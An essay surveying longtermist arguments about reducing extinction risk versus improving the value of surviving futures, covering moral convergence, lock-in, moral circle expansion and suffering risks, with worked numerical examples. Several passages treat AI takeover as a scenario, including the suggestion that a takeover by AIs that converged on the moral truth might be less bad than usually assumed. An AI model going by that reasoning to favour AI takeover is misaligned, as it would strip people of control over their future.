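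If S rose to 1, the expected value would rise from S × F to F, a gain of (1 − S) × F. If F rose to 1 instead, the expected value would rise to S, a gain of S × (1 − F). These gains are equal when F = S. When F is lower than S, there is more to gain from improving the futures in which we survive than from making survival certain.

For example, suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Ending all risk of catastrophe adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. As Forethought points out, raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as ending the risk.

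| S | F | Value of one more percentage point of F, relative to one more of S | Value of closing the whole gap in F, relative to the gap in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

The last two columns differ because the gaps differ in size. When S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, a one-percentage-point increase closes a twentieth of the gap in S but only a ninetieth of the gap in F. Forethought prefers to compare closing whole gaps, or equal fractions of them, and thinks the true ratio is around 100. But closing the gap in F would mean making every surviving future turn out as well as the luckiest one in ten thousand futures. Nobody knows how to do that, and near-complete safety from extinction is easier to imagine.

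In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1 per cent. He moved close to 10 per cent because of the arguments about convergence and moral trade in Forethought's later essay, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after analysing them in more depth. With S at 0.8, raising F from 1 to 10 per cent reduces the ratio between the gaps from 396 to 36.

### Adding the chance of convergence

Convergence affects the comparison through F. Suppose a surviving civilisation achieves 90 per cent of the possible value if its people converge on the correct moral view and act on it, and 5 per cent if they don't. If *c* is the probability that they do, then:

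F = 0.9*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*)

The table shows the results when S is 0.8.

| Chance of convergence | F | Gain from ending all risk of catastrophe | Gain from raising F to 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.753 | 64 |
| 10% | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.692 | 26 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.095 | 0.420 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 0.815 | 0.163 | 0.148 | 0.9 |

Survival becomes the larger problem only when convergence is more than about 88 per cent likely. For someone who gives humanity an even chance of surviving the century, that threshold falls to about 53 per cent. MacAskill's range for F would fit a chance of convergence between 0 and 6 per cent, though part of his F comes from bargaining among people who never converge.

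The result also depends on how good a future with convergence would be. People might agree on the right view and still lose most of the possible value, for example because competition or earlier commitments prevented them from acting on it. If they achieved only 30 per cent of that value, the gap in F would be about nine times as large as the gap in S, even if convergence were certain.

The early draft *Should we expect moral convergence?* says that if convergence is 50 per cent likely, it is hard to deny that the best plan is to get civilisation into a good enough state and let future people take over. If the chance is one in a billion, cutting the risk of extinction by a percentage point raises the chance of the best outcome by only one in 100 billion, so promoting particular values looks better. The draft also considers a plan in which altruists keep reinvesting their money until they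 control a large share of the world's resources, and then steer humanity themselves. This might be worth doing even if it meant missing 99 per cent of the opportunities to reduce existential risk.

However, that contrast holds only if futures without convergence are worth almost nothing. If they are worth 5 per cent as much as the best future, preventing extinction keeps a good part of its value no matter how unlikely convergence is. Steering humanity also requires altruists who know which direction is right. One reader of the draft objected that if convergence is very unlikely, our own moral views are probably not on the right track either.

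Another argument in the draft is that philosophy is too difficult for anyone to put the chance of convergence below 1 per cent, and that for most people 1 per cent is enough to favour preventing extinction. In the model above, 1 per cent isn't enough by itself, because the gap in F is still 64 times as large. It might be enough for someone who thought that nobody could predictably improve F. The draft expresses distrust of probabilities that stay high only because a lower number would seem overconfident, and more sympathy for investing heavily in both kinds of work.

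### What an extra unit of effort achieves

These ratios compare the sizes of the two problems, but they don't show where a given sum would do more good. Suppose a billion dollars could either cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points or raise F by 0.01 percentage points. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, spending it on survival adds 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, while spending it on F adds 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008. Survival is the better investment here, even though raising F to 1 would add 36 times as much value as raising S to 1.

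Forethought guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. People already want to survive. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Hardly anyone cares as much about what happens in distant galaxies. This explains why work on F is neglected, but it also makes the work harder, because those doing it must first persuade people to care.

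If we guess that work on F is 10 times as neglected as work on survival but 100 times less tractable, which is more valuable depends on the size of the gap in F. If that gap is 100 times as large as the gap in survival, work on F is 10 times as valuable. If it is only 1.9 times as large, work on survival is about five times as valuable. Forethought therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in value, and it thinks its argument is most likely to fail on tractability.

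Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than the average value of F suggests, because the worlds that need saving are probably worse than average. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The average F is 10 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the probability that the world is badly run is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95 per cent. The expected value of F is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the average.

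Convergence would make this correction much smaller, because a badly run world could recover. If F were 85 per cent in the well-run world and 75 per cent in the badly run one, the saved future would be worth 75.5 per cent on average, compared with 80 per cent overall. Some saved worlds may also be unusually valuable. If computers can in principle do far more with the same computation than they do now, AI may become dangerous sooner, but a civilisation that survives it could also create more value. Forethought thinks this effect is probably weaker, but calls the question debatable.

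### Where preventing lock-in fits

Preventing a lock-in that would make the future worthless raises S, while preventing one that would leave the future mediocre raises F. A single action can also affect both. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the effects of an action *x* as follows:

Gain = (Pₓ − P₀)K₀ + Pₓ(Kₓ − K₀)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Pₓ and Kₓ are their values if someone takes the action, and P₀ and K₀ are their values if she wastes the opportunity. The part of the gain before the plus sign comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the rest comes from changing the future we get if we avoid it.

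The world government described earlier would end a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable forever. If a surviving civilisation would otherwise be worth 100, the net gain is (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. If later generations would instead correct the flaw, the loss of 5 shrinks almost to zero and the net gain is about 1.

Bostrom suggests that sufficiently good civilisations approach the optimal track. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. If so, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent, and nearly any action to improve civilisations that were already that good would hardly matter. But civilisations could converge on more than one outcome, and most people are unsure whether they would converge at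 all. If we give some weight to the view that futures are either excellent or worthless and some to the view that their value varies continuously, many futures still have intermediate expected value.

Convergence also takes time, and early lock-in would stop it. Suppose half of surviving civilisations lock in their values early and achieve only 5 per cent of what was possible, while the other half have a 90 per cent chance of converging and so achieve an expected 81.5 per cent. F is then 0.5 × 0.815 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.43. With S at 0.8, preventing all early lock-in would add 0.31 to the expected value, while ending all risk of catastrophe would add only 0.09.

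On these figures, someone confident of convergence should worry more about early lock-in than about extinction. If the chance of convergence were 10 per cent, preventing all early lock-in would add only about 0.03, because people would seldom reach the right view even if they were free to. Which values won would then matter more.

### If other minds would converge too

The model also sets the value of the future at zero if humanity dies out. But the same forces that would lead humans to the correct view might lead other beings to it. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if only humans died out, and that there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. If the chances are 60 and 50 per cent, the probability that another civilisation takes our place is 0.6 + 0.4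 × 0.5, or 80 per cent.

How much this helps depends on who would converge. Suppose a human future is worth 0.9 if humans converge and 0.05 if they don't, and the successors' future is worth 0.9 if they converge on the same view as humans would and 0.01 if they don't.

| Who would converge | Human future | Successor's future | Expected loss if humans die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.042 |
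| Humans only | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.892 |
| Humans, aliens and AIs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

Human extinction is about five times as bad if only humans would converge on the moral truth as it is if everyone would. If everyone would, the loss could be even smaller. *Should we expect moral convergence?* suggests that if humanity is doing worse than a typical intelligent species would, a species that replaced us might have a better chance of finding the moral truth than we do.

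However, if another species took 500 million years to build a civilisation to replace ours, the expansion of the universe would by then have put about a tenth of what is now reachable out of reach, at the rate Ord gives. The possible replacements also depend on the kind of disaster. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave apes, crows and octopuses alive, while a disaster that sterilised the planet would leave aliens as the only possible replacement.

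An AI takeover would require no such wait, because the successors would already exist. If they converged on the moral truth and were willing to act on it, the takeover might be much less bad than people usually think.

The possibility of aliens also lowers F. Suppose humanity is on course for a future worth 10, the best feasible future is worth 100, and in either case we would displace aliens who would have created something worth 3. We would then expect to add 7 out of a possible 97, so F is about 7 per cent instead of 10. An AI that took over and filled space with worthless structures would also displace these aliens, so its takeover would be worse than extinction. Work to prevent such a takeover would then count as work on F. To avoid this, Forethought suggests treating the value of such a takeover as zero and measuring other outcomes from there.

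If moral views do not converge, the possibility that another species would replace us may be a reason to protect humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that what we would value on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so we should prefer a future shaped by humans to one shaped by another species. This can make survival the better outcome even for someone who expects a human future to be bad. Suppose she values a human future at −10 and thinks that, if we went extinct, there would be an even chance of another civilisation replacing us and producing a future worth −30. If a future with no replacement is worth 0, extinction has an expected value of −15, so survival is better by 5.

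Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that F is probably positive without convergence. People can value so many things that those who don't share our values are much more likely to care about something we are neutral about than to want exactly what we hate. Such people could still do great harm without meaning to, as farmers do to chickens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that a future in which humans or their descendants settle space has a positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, but not on views that give much more weight to preventing suffering.

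### Acting as if convergence is broad

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humans would converge without aliens and AIs converging too, since anything strong enough to bring humans to exactly the same view would probably bring the others to it as well. That leaves broad convergence or almost none. They give two reasons in Forethought's essay for acting mainly on the assumption that convergence is broad.

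A person can achieve more if many people would converge on what matters than if almost nobody would. If almost nobody would converge, the best way to improve the future by your own standards might be to seek power. Suppose you have a billionth of all the power in the world, and the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would achieve if you had all the power. If a lifetime of successful power-seeking multiplied your share by a hundred, the future would reach about a millionth of that value.

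Now suppose convergence is broad, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000 would then add about a millionth of the best feasible value, since 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001. Raising F by slightly more than one in a million would add the same amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that someone who devoted her life to either task could achieve more. They set F at only 0.1 even with broad convergence, so they aren't assuming that convergence would make a great future likely.

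This argument compares what a person could achieve in each case, but the cases may not be equally likely. If broad convergence had a 1 per cent chance, work suited to that case would be worth choosing only if it achieved 99 times as much there as the alternative would achieve in the other case. A mathematician who joined a well-run project on pandemic prevention might achieve that much, but many people would not. The comparison also leaves out some downsides of power-seeking, such as the harm done when many people try it at once.

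The other reason is that more may be at stake if convergence is broad. MacAskill expects that in that case he would, on reflection, care more about how the whole universe goes, though he regards this as much more debatable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of convergence, and that everything matters ten times as much if it happens. The gap in F is then about 4 times as large as the gap in S, down from 26. But if the convergence is broad, successors could recover some of what extinction would lose, which pushes the ratio back up.

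### How much the choice to stop is worth

Even if we don't predict convergence, survival has some option value, because survivors can still choose what to do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine the choice not to settle space if survivors learn that doing so would be bad. They conclude that this option adds some value, but not very much.

To decide against settling space, later generations would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what settlement would involve. They would also have to act on that decision despite strong economic incentives, and coordinate so well that no group went ahead alone. A civilisation slightly wiser than ours that fell short on any of these would settle space anyway. The option not to settle is therefore worth little unless people improve in several ways at once.

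A more serious problem is that people good enough to stop would seldom need to. If they cared enough about others to give up settling space, they would probably have treated others well up to that point. The indifferent or malicious rulers of the worst futures wouldn't stop.

Suppose half of all futures have kind rulers and half have indifferent ones. Under kind rulers, settling space is worth 80 in nine cases out of ten and −20 in the tenth. Under indifferent rulers, it is always worth −60. If only the kind rulers would stop when settling was bad, the option to stop adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 to the expected value. Someone who assumed that all rulers would stop when settling was bad would expect the option to add 31.

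Brauner and Grosse-Holz also built a numerical model, in which the option was worth 0.07 when they were 90 per cent confident that the value of the future lay between −0.9 and 0.9. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, being able to stop every bad future would be worth about 0.22, so the realistic option is worth roughly a third of that. The gain is modest, but it could be the main reason to prefer survival for someone who thinks good and bad futures are evenly balanced.

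The estimate leaves out other things that survivors could learn, such as which experiences are worth creating or which animals are conscious. Convergence would make the option to act on this knowledge more valuable, because more civilisations would choose well. But survival doesn't keep every option open. For example, it may be impossible to reverse space settlement once thousands of separate societies have settled different stars.

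Brauner and Grosse-Holz still favour reducing the risk of extinction, partly because measures against pandemics and nuclear war also prevent disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. The societies that recovered from such disasters might have worse values than ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these lesser disasters does half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. Some work that people would count under S therefore also raises F.

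### If the danger doesn't pass

The S and F model treats the chance of surviving later centuries as fixed, which hides how much depends on it. The philosopher David Thorstad explores this in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a model of Ord's in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v* and every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

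V = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth 4*v*. Surviving this century is worth 5*v*, which is the *v* gained this century plus the 4*v* expected afterwards. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.1 × 5*v* = 0.5*v*. If the risk is 2 per cent per century, surviving is worth 50*v*, but halving the risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain is again 0.5*v*. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only *v*.

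In this model, halving this century's risk is worth the same however high the risk per century is. Each percentage point of reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, because whoever survives this century will probably die in one of the next few. If the value of each century grows over time, reducing the risk is worth more, especially if the risk is low. For example, if each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20 per cent per century and 49,950*v* when it is 0.2 per cent.

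For someone who expects great danger, cutting risk now is very valuable only if the danger will soon pass. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent per century for a while and then drops.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
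| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they don't explain how wisdom would cut the risk enough. For example, greater unity would lead countries to consider everyone's safety as well as their own. But a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would then consider only twenty times as many people as before, and India and China, which each have over 15 per cent, less than seven times as many. He thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

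Thorstad takes more seriously an argument from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risks people fear most, such as engineered viruses, come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also aim one at Earth. Each country also has an incentive to leave the spending to others.

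Continuing danger doesn't by itself make work on values the better choice, because a civilisation that soon dies out has little time to benefit from good values. At 20 per cent risk per century, making every surviving century a tenth better is worth 0.4*v*, which is more than the 0.1*v* from cutting this century's risk by a tenth but still modest. Continuing danger makes work that helps people alive now more attractive relative to both, because its benefits don't depend on later centuries.

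Danger also makes a civilisation less likely to survive long enough to converge. If reaching the correct view takes ten centuries, a civilisation facing a 20 per cent risk in each has an 11 per cent chance of lasting that long, compared with 99 per cent if the risk is 0.1 per cent. Someone who expects people to become wise enough to converge has some reason to expect them to be wise enough to avoid destroying themselves, so the chances of convergence and safety may be correlated.

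Thorstad sets aside one other possibility, that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage every risk. In his model, that would make surviving until then extremely valuable. But a power strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might also be strong enough to lock in its own values. Humanity could then survive for a billion years without becoming any more likely to converge.

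## The case for improving values and institutions directly

People who doubt that survivors would correct their own values have a reason to improve values now, or at least to stop anyone from locking them in too early. Much of the argument for improving values now has come from animal advocates.

### Widening the moral circle

Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue that people who want to improve the far future should try to extend moral consideration to all sentient beings, those that can have good or bad experiences. Their premises are that every sentient being matters at least somewhat and that people now ignore the interests of many of them. Someone can accept both without being a utilitarian or thinking that a beetle matters as much as a child.

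Most sentient beings in the far future may be artificial. If people learn to build conscious software, they may not notice that it suffers, or may not care. Anthis and Paez think that women and children are unlikely to lose the moral standing they have gained, but that the moral circle could stop growing before it includes artificial minds. They therefore recommend focusing on groups now at its edge, especially farmed animals. Winning legal personhood for a few animals, for example, might later help artificial minds gain it too.

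This strategy works only if concern for one group leads to concern for others. Anthis and Paez point out that William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, also helped found the society that became the RSPCA. They cite psychological studies in which people who saw a sharp divide between humans and animals tended to be more racially prejudiced.

These are mostly correlations. Someone who dislikes cruelty may oppose both slavery and bear-baiting without either view causing the other, in which case persuading them to care about pigs might not change their other views. Brown's account of how the women's rights movement grew out of the campaign against slavery is better evidence that one moral cause can lead to another. But concern doesn't always spread. In 1933 Nazi Germany passed one of the strictest animal protection laws in Europe while it was taking away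 the rights of Jews.

Concern may also do little to change behaviour. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which 87 per cent of American adults agreed that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet about 99 per cent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has hardly changed since 1999. Cheap substitutes for meat might therefore help animals more than further persuasion would.

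People could also widen the moral circle too far. Suppose 100 people share 1,000 units of resources and decide to split them equally with 900 machines. Each person's share falls from 10 units to 1, and if the machines feel nothing, nine-tenths of the resources are wasted. Anthis and Paez reply that societies have wrongly excluded beings far more often than they have wrongly included them, and that we should weigh each moral theory by how likely it is to be right. If a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and mistreating a sentient machine would be 20 times as bad as the burden of protecting it, the expected benefit of protection is twice the burden. This reasoning supports protections against cruelty, if they need few resources, more strongly than it supports giving machines equal shares or votes, which could transfer most of a society's wealth or power to machines that feel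 nothing.

### Do campaigns for values cancel out?

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) discusses campaigns to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors in the hope that the change will last. He thinks it far-fetched that such a campaign could affect how a distant society uses its resources, but he mainly objects that success would not be particularly desirable. Anthis and Paez give two of his reasons: people's moral values change when they reflect, and campaigns for competing values may be zero-sum.

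For example, suppose missionaries and atheists each spend $10 million trying to convert the same people, and each side wins converts in proportion to its spending. Each side wins half the converts. If both double their spending, each still wins half, and together they have spent another $20 million without changing the result. As with Ord's opposed donors, both sides would do better to spend the money on something they both value.

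This objection is weaker when nobody wants the opposite outcome for its own sake. Meat producers lobby against animal welfare laws to keep their costs down, and hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer. If a law made eggs slightly more expensive and spared millions of hens severe pain, people who care about hens would gain far more by their own standards than other people would lose.

The objection about reflection depends on timing. Suppose a campaign raises the share of people who care about animals from 20 to 30 per cent, but reflection would eventually raise it to 90 per cent anyway. The campaign then affects the far future only if values become permanent before people have reflected. If there is a 25 per cent chance of that, the expected long-term gain is 2.5 percentage points. If reflection would change hardly anyone's mind, the whole gain of 10 points could last.

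Brian Tomasik, who debated Christiano in the comments on his post, has argued elsewhere that spreading values is often more important than reducing the risk of extinction. Tomasik mainly wants to prevent suffering. People who mainly want to create happiness could regard a future shaped by other people's values as a missed opportunity, but for someone with Tomasik's priorities, it might contain enough suffering to be worse than extinction. That person has a strong reason to campaign for their values rather than trust what others would conclude on reflection. But people with opposite values can reason the same way, which leads back to the contest that Christiano wanted to avoid.

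Campaigns can also be useful without permanently changing public opinion. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* suggests that they may inspire more people to work on neglected problems. For example, if a campaign recruits researchers who find a reliable test for sentience, the test will still exist after the public loses interest.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

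S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Anthis and Paez describe how such suffering could be a side effect, for example if people used sentient machines for construction or entertainment without caring how they felt. Someone might also cause it deliberately, out of sadism or to carry out a threat.

They ask readers to imagine creating a new world. There is a 99 per cent chance that everyone in it will have a life better than any human has ever had, and a 1 per cent chance that everyone will have a life worse than any human has ever had. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad outcome is worth −*k*, the expected value is:

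0.99 − 0.01*k*

If the bad outcome is as bad as the good one is good, *k* is 1 and the world is worth creating, with an expected value of 0.98. If *k* is more than 99, the world is not worth creating. Someone who thinks 100 days of bliss could not make up for one day of torture may set *k* that high. If only suffering matters, even a tiny chance of the bad outcome is unacceptable.

Anthis and Paez add that even people who reject such views should give them some weight. The result can then depend on how extreme the views are. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that *k* is 1 and 10 per cent confident that it is 200. Averaging over the two views, she values the new world at 0.78. If the second figure is 1,000 instead, the view she considers unlikely is enough to make the average negative, at about −0.02.

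*Beyond Existential Risk* shows how someone could reach a similar conclusion from common intuitions about size. Many people feel that a utopia ten times as large would not be ten times as good. But suppose the solar system will be full of beings in agony, and a new technology would either multiply their number by ten or end civilisation painlessly before the agony begins. If ten times as many beings in agony is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is over 90 per cent.

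If there is a low upper limit on how good the future can be but no limit on how bad it can be, even a one in 10²² chance of the worst possible future would make survival bad in expectation, because about 10²² star systems are within reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* presents this as a problem for anyone who defends a focus on existential risk by saying that value has a low upper limit.

In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, independent researcher Michael St Jules gave a different reason to put better values before survival. He thinks creating a happy person doesn't make the world better, but that if people are going to exist, it matters how well their lives go. On this view, preventing extinction would benefit mainly the billions of people alive now, while improving the long-term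 future could affect far more.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied with an argument against the view that creating happy people is neutral. The table shows a version of it with slightly different numbers. Each number is a person's lifetime wellbeing, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
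| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

B seems clearly better than A, because it has two happy people in place of a miserable one. B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels of wellbeing. D seems better than C, because it has the same people and a total of 10 instead of 9. D is therefore better than A. But D only adds a happy person to A, so if creating happy people is neutral, D can't be better than A.

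St Jules found the example compelling, but took it as a reason to doubt that there is a single ranking of outcomes. People who prioritize preventing suffering can also reject the step from C to D, because person 2 would be miserable so that person 3 could be happier. Mogensen's argument is therefore more effective against people who think only that creating happy people is neutral than against people who also give suffering extra weight.

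Defenders of survival can also question how much suffering the future would contain. Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, expects our descendants to use very little of their energy in ways that cause suffering, whether by accident or on purpose. If they used 0.1 per cent of their energy that way and the rest to create happiness, the future would be bad only if suffering counted about a thousand times as much as happiness per unit of energy. But John also said that maximising pleasure leaves him fairly unmoved while maximising suffering sounds awful, which made him less sure about extreme cases.

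Even someone who expects the future to be bad has little reason to want human extinction. Wild animals would keep suffering with nobody to help them, and another civilisation might treat its own victims no better. An attempt to cause extinction would be mass murder, and could start a conflict in which people carry out terrible threats. People who prioritise preventing suffering can do more by making the future safer if humanity survives. Anthis and Paez, for example, mention research on designing advanced AI systems that are less likely to cause astronomical harm.

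### Keeping the choice open

Another option is to improve the conditions under which people choose their values, without deciding what those values should be. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests treaties that lapse unless countries renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and rules that keep any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. It also favours encouraging moral debate before anyone makes a permanent choice.

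These measures would matter little to the far future under a view the article calls Dichotomy. On this view, almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or close to some very high value. We could make the highly valuable futures more likely, but we could not produce anything in between. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if the value of possible futures varies continuously.

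Dichotomy could be true even if moral views don't converge. If the best use of resources is a thousand times as good as almost any other, a civilisation that doesn't aim for it will miss nearly all the possible value. The article is agnostic about whether the best use is that much better. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the intensity of the light or sound, and pleasure may work similarly.

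Different groups might control different parts of space, and the best use of resources might be a thousand times as good as the other uses. In that case, if a group that knows the best use controls 1 per cent of all resources, the future achieves about 1.1 per cent of the possible value, and if the group controls 2 per cent, about 2.1 per cent. Giving better views slightly more influence before people divide up space could therefore nearly double the value of the future without preventing any catastrophe.

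Spreading power more widely makes it more likely that someone with the correct view has some, but it can also be dangerous. Suppose each person who controls a certain weapon has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 1 per cent if ten people control such weapons, and about 63 per cent if a thousand do. Societies can reduce this danger by spreading political power widely while strictly limiting access to the most dangerous technology, though someone then has to enforce the limits.

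These measures are also not entirely neutral between values. In the discussion that Tremlett hosted, John said that attempts to change the long-term future are power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified. This seems less true of people who try to disperse power, since they also limit their own. But *Beyond Existential Risk* calls for responsible and humble people to design lasting institutions, and for ideologues to have no part in it. Whoever decides who counts as an ideologue would have great influence over which values survive.

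Open debate may not keep a variety of views alive, either. Tremlett wondered whether creeds that require followers to reject all other creeds and to convert outsiders tend to replace tolerant ones. If so, a free society might end up agreeing on one of the intolerant creeds.

### Allies, neglect and fading effects

The discussion was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025. Forum users voted on whether additional work does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". John put himself at 36 per cent disagreement with the view that reducing the chance of extinction does more good, but said he spends more of his own resources on extinction risk, partly because he would prefer not to die in his thirties.

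The votes are hard to interpret because "our" referred to all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that would not necessarily count as extinction. Under this definition, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would wipe out all life on Earth, and he doubted that the AI itself would count as life. MacAskill pointed out that most work to make AI safe would count as improving the futures in which we survive. People could therefore vote on opposite sides and still agree that preventing an AI takeover is the most urgent task.

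OscarD asked whether the larger number of people who will help to prevent extinction matters more than the greater neglect of work on values. MacAskill thought the neglect mattered more. MacAskill also used the value of a statistical life to calculate how much Americans would pay to avoid a catastrophe. Tremlett doubted this calculation because officials use that value to choose between much smaller safety measures.

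MacAskill thought work on values could be tractable mainly because of the history of work on AI risk. A decade earlier, he said, almost nobody outside two small institutes could find a place to work on the risk of an AI takeover, and he had doubted that such work could achieve much. By 2025 there were dozens of organisations. This shows that a field can grow quickly, but people tend to remember the fields that did. AI risk researchers can also test their ideas on existing systems, whereas nobody alive now will see whether today's work on values improved life in other galaxies.

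Mogensen also raised the problem that extinction lasts forever, while changes in values may fade. Suppose a campaign raises support for a better view by 10 percentage points, and half of the remaining gain disappears every 50 years. If values become permanent, or "locked in", after 50 years, 5 points of the gain remain, but if lock-in takes 500 years, only about 0.01 points remain. Mogensen therefore asked whether the case for improving values depends on an early lock-in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

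*Beyond Existential Risk* adds that even if the effects of every change except extinction faded, Bostrom's rule of preventing all existential catastrophes would not follow. The better rule would be to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. Preventing an AI takeover would then matter much less, because an AI that killed all humans could continue the civilisation they had started.

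### What both sides can support

When another participant asked what people would do differently if they changed sides, OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. He said a wiser and more cautious transition to advanced AI would both reduce the risk of extinction and improve the futures in which people survive. He still expected someone focused on extinction to put more into keeping AI systems under control and deflecting asteroids, and someone focused on values to put more into the rights of digital minds.

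Both sides also have reason to stop any person or group from seizing power irreversibly. A permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe, and even a fairly decent dictator could make a civilisation's mistakes permanent. People who give priority to preventing suffering should be especially worried about rulers nobody can stop. Legislatures could, for example, require independent inspection of military AI systems to check they don't secretly obey one person.

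The two sides disagree when preventing a catastrophe requires a great concentration of power, as with the world government that ends the threat of bioterrorism. Sometimes a less drastic measure can avoid the conflict. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which does not require a world government. Suppose such checks halved the 1 per cent risk of extinction and made civilisation 0.1 per cent less valuable. The expected value would be 0.995 × 99.9, or about 99.4, compared with 99 with no action and 95 under the world government.
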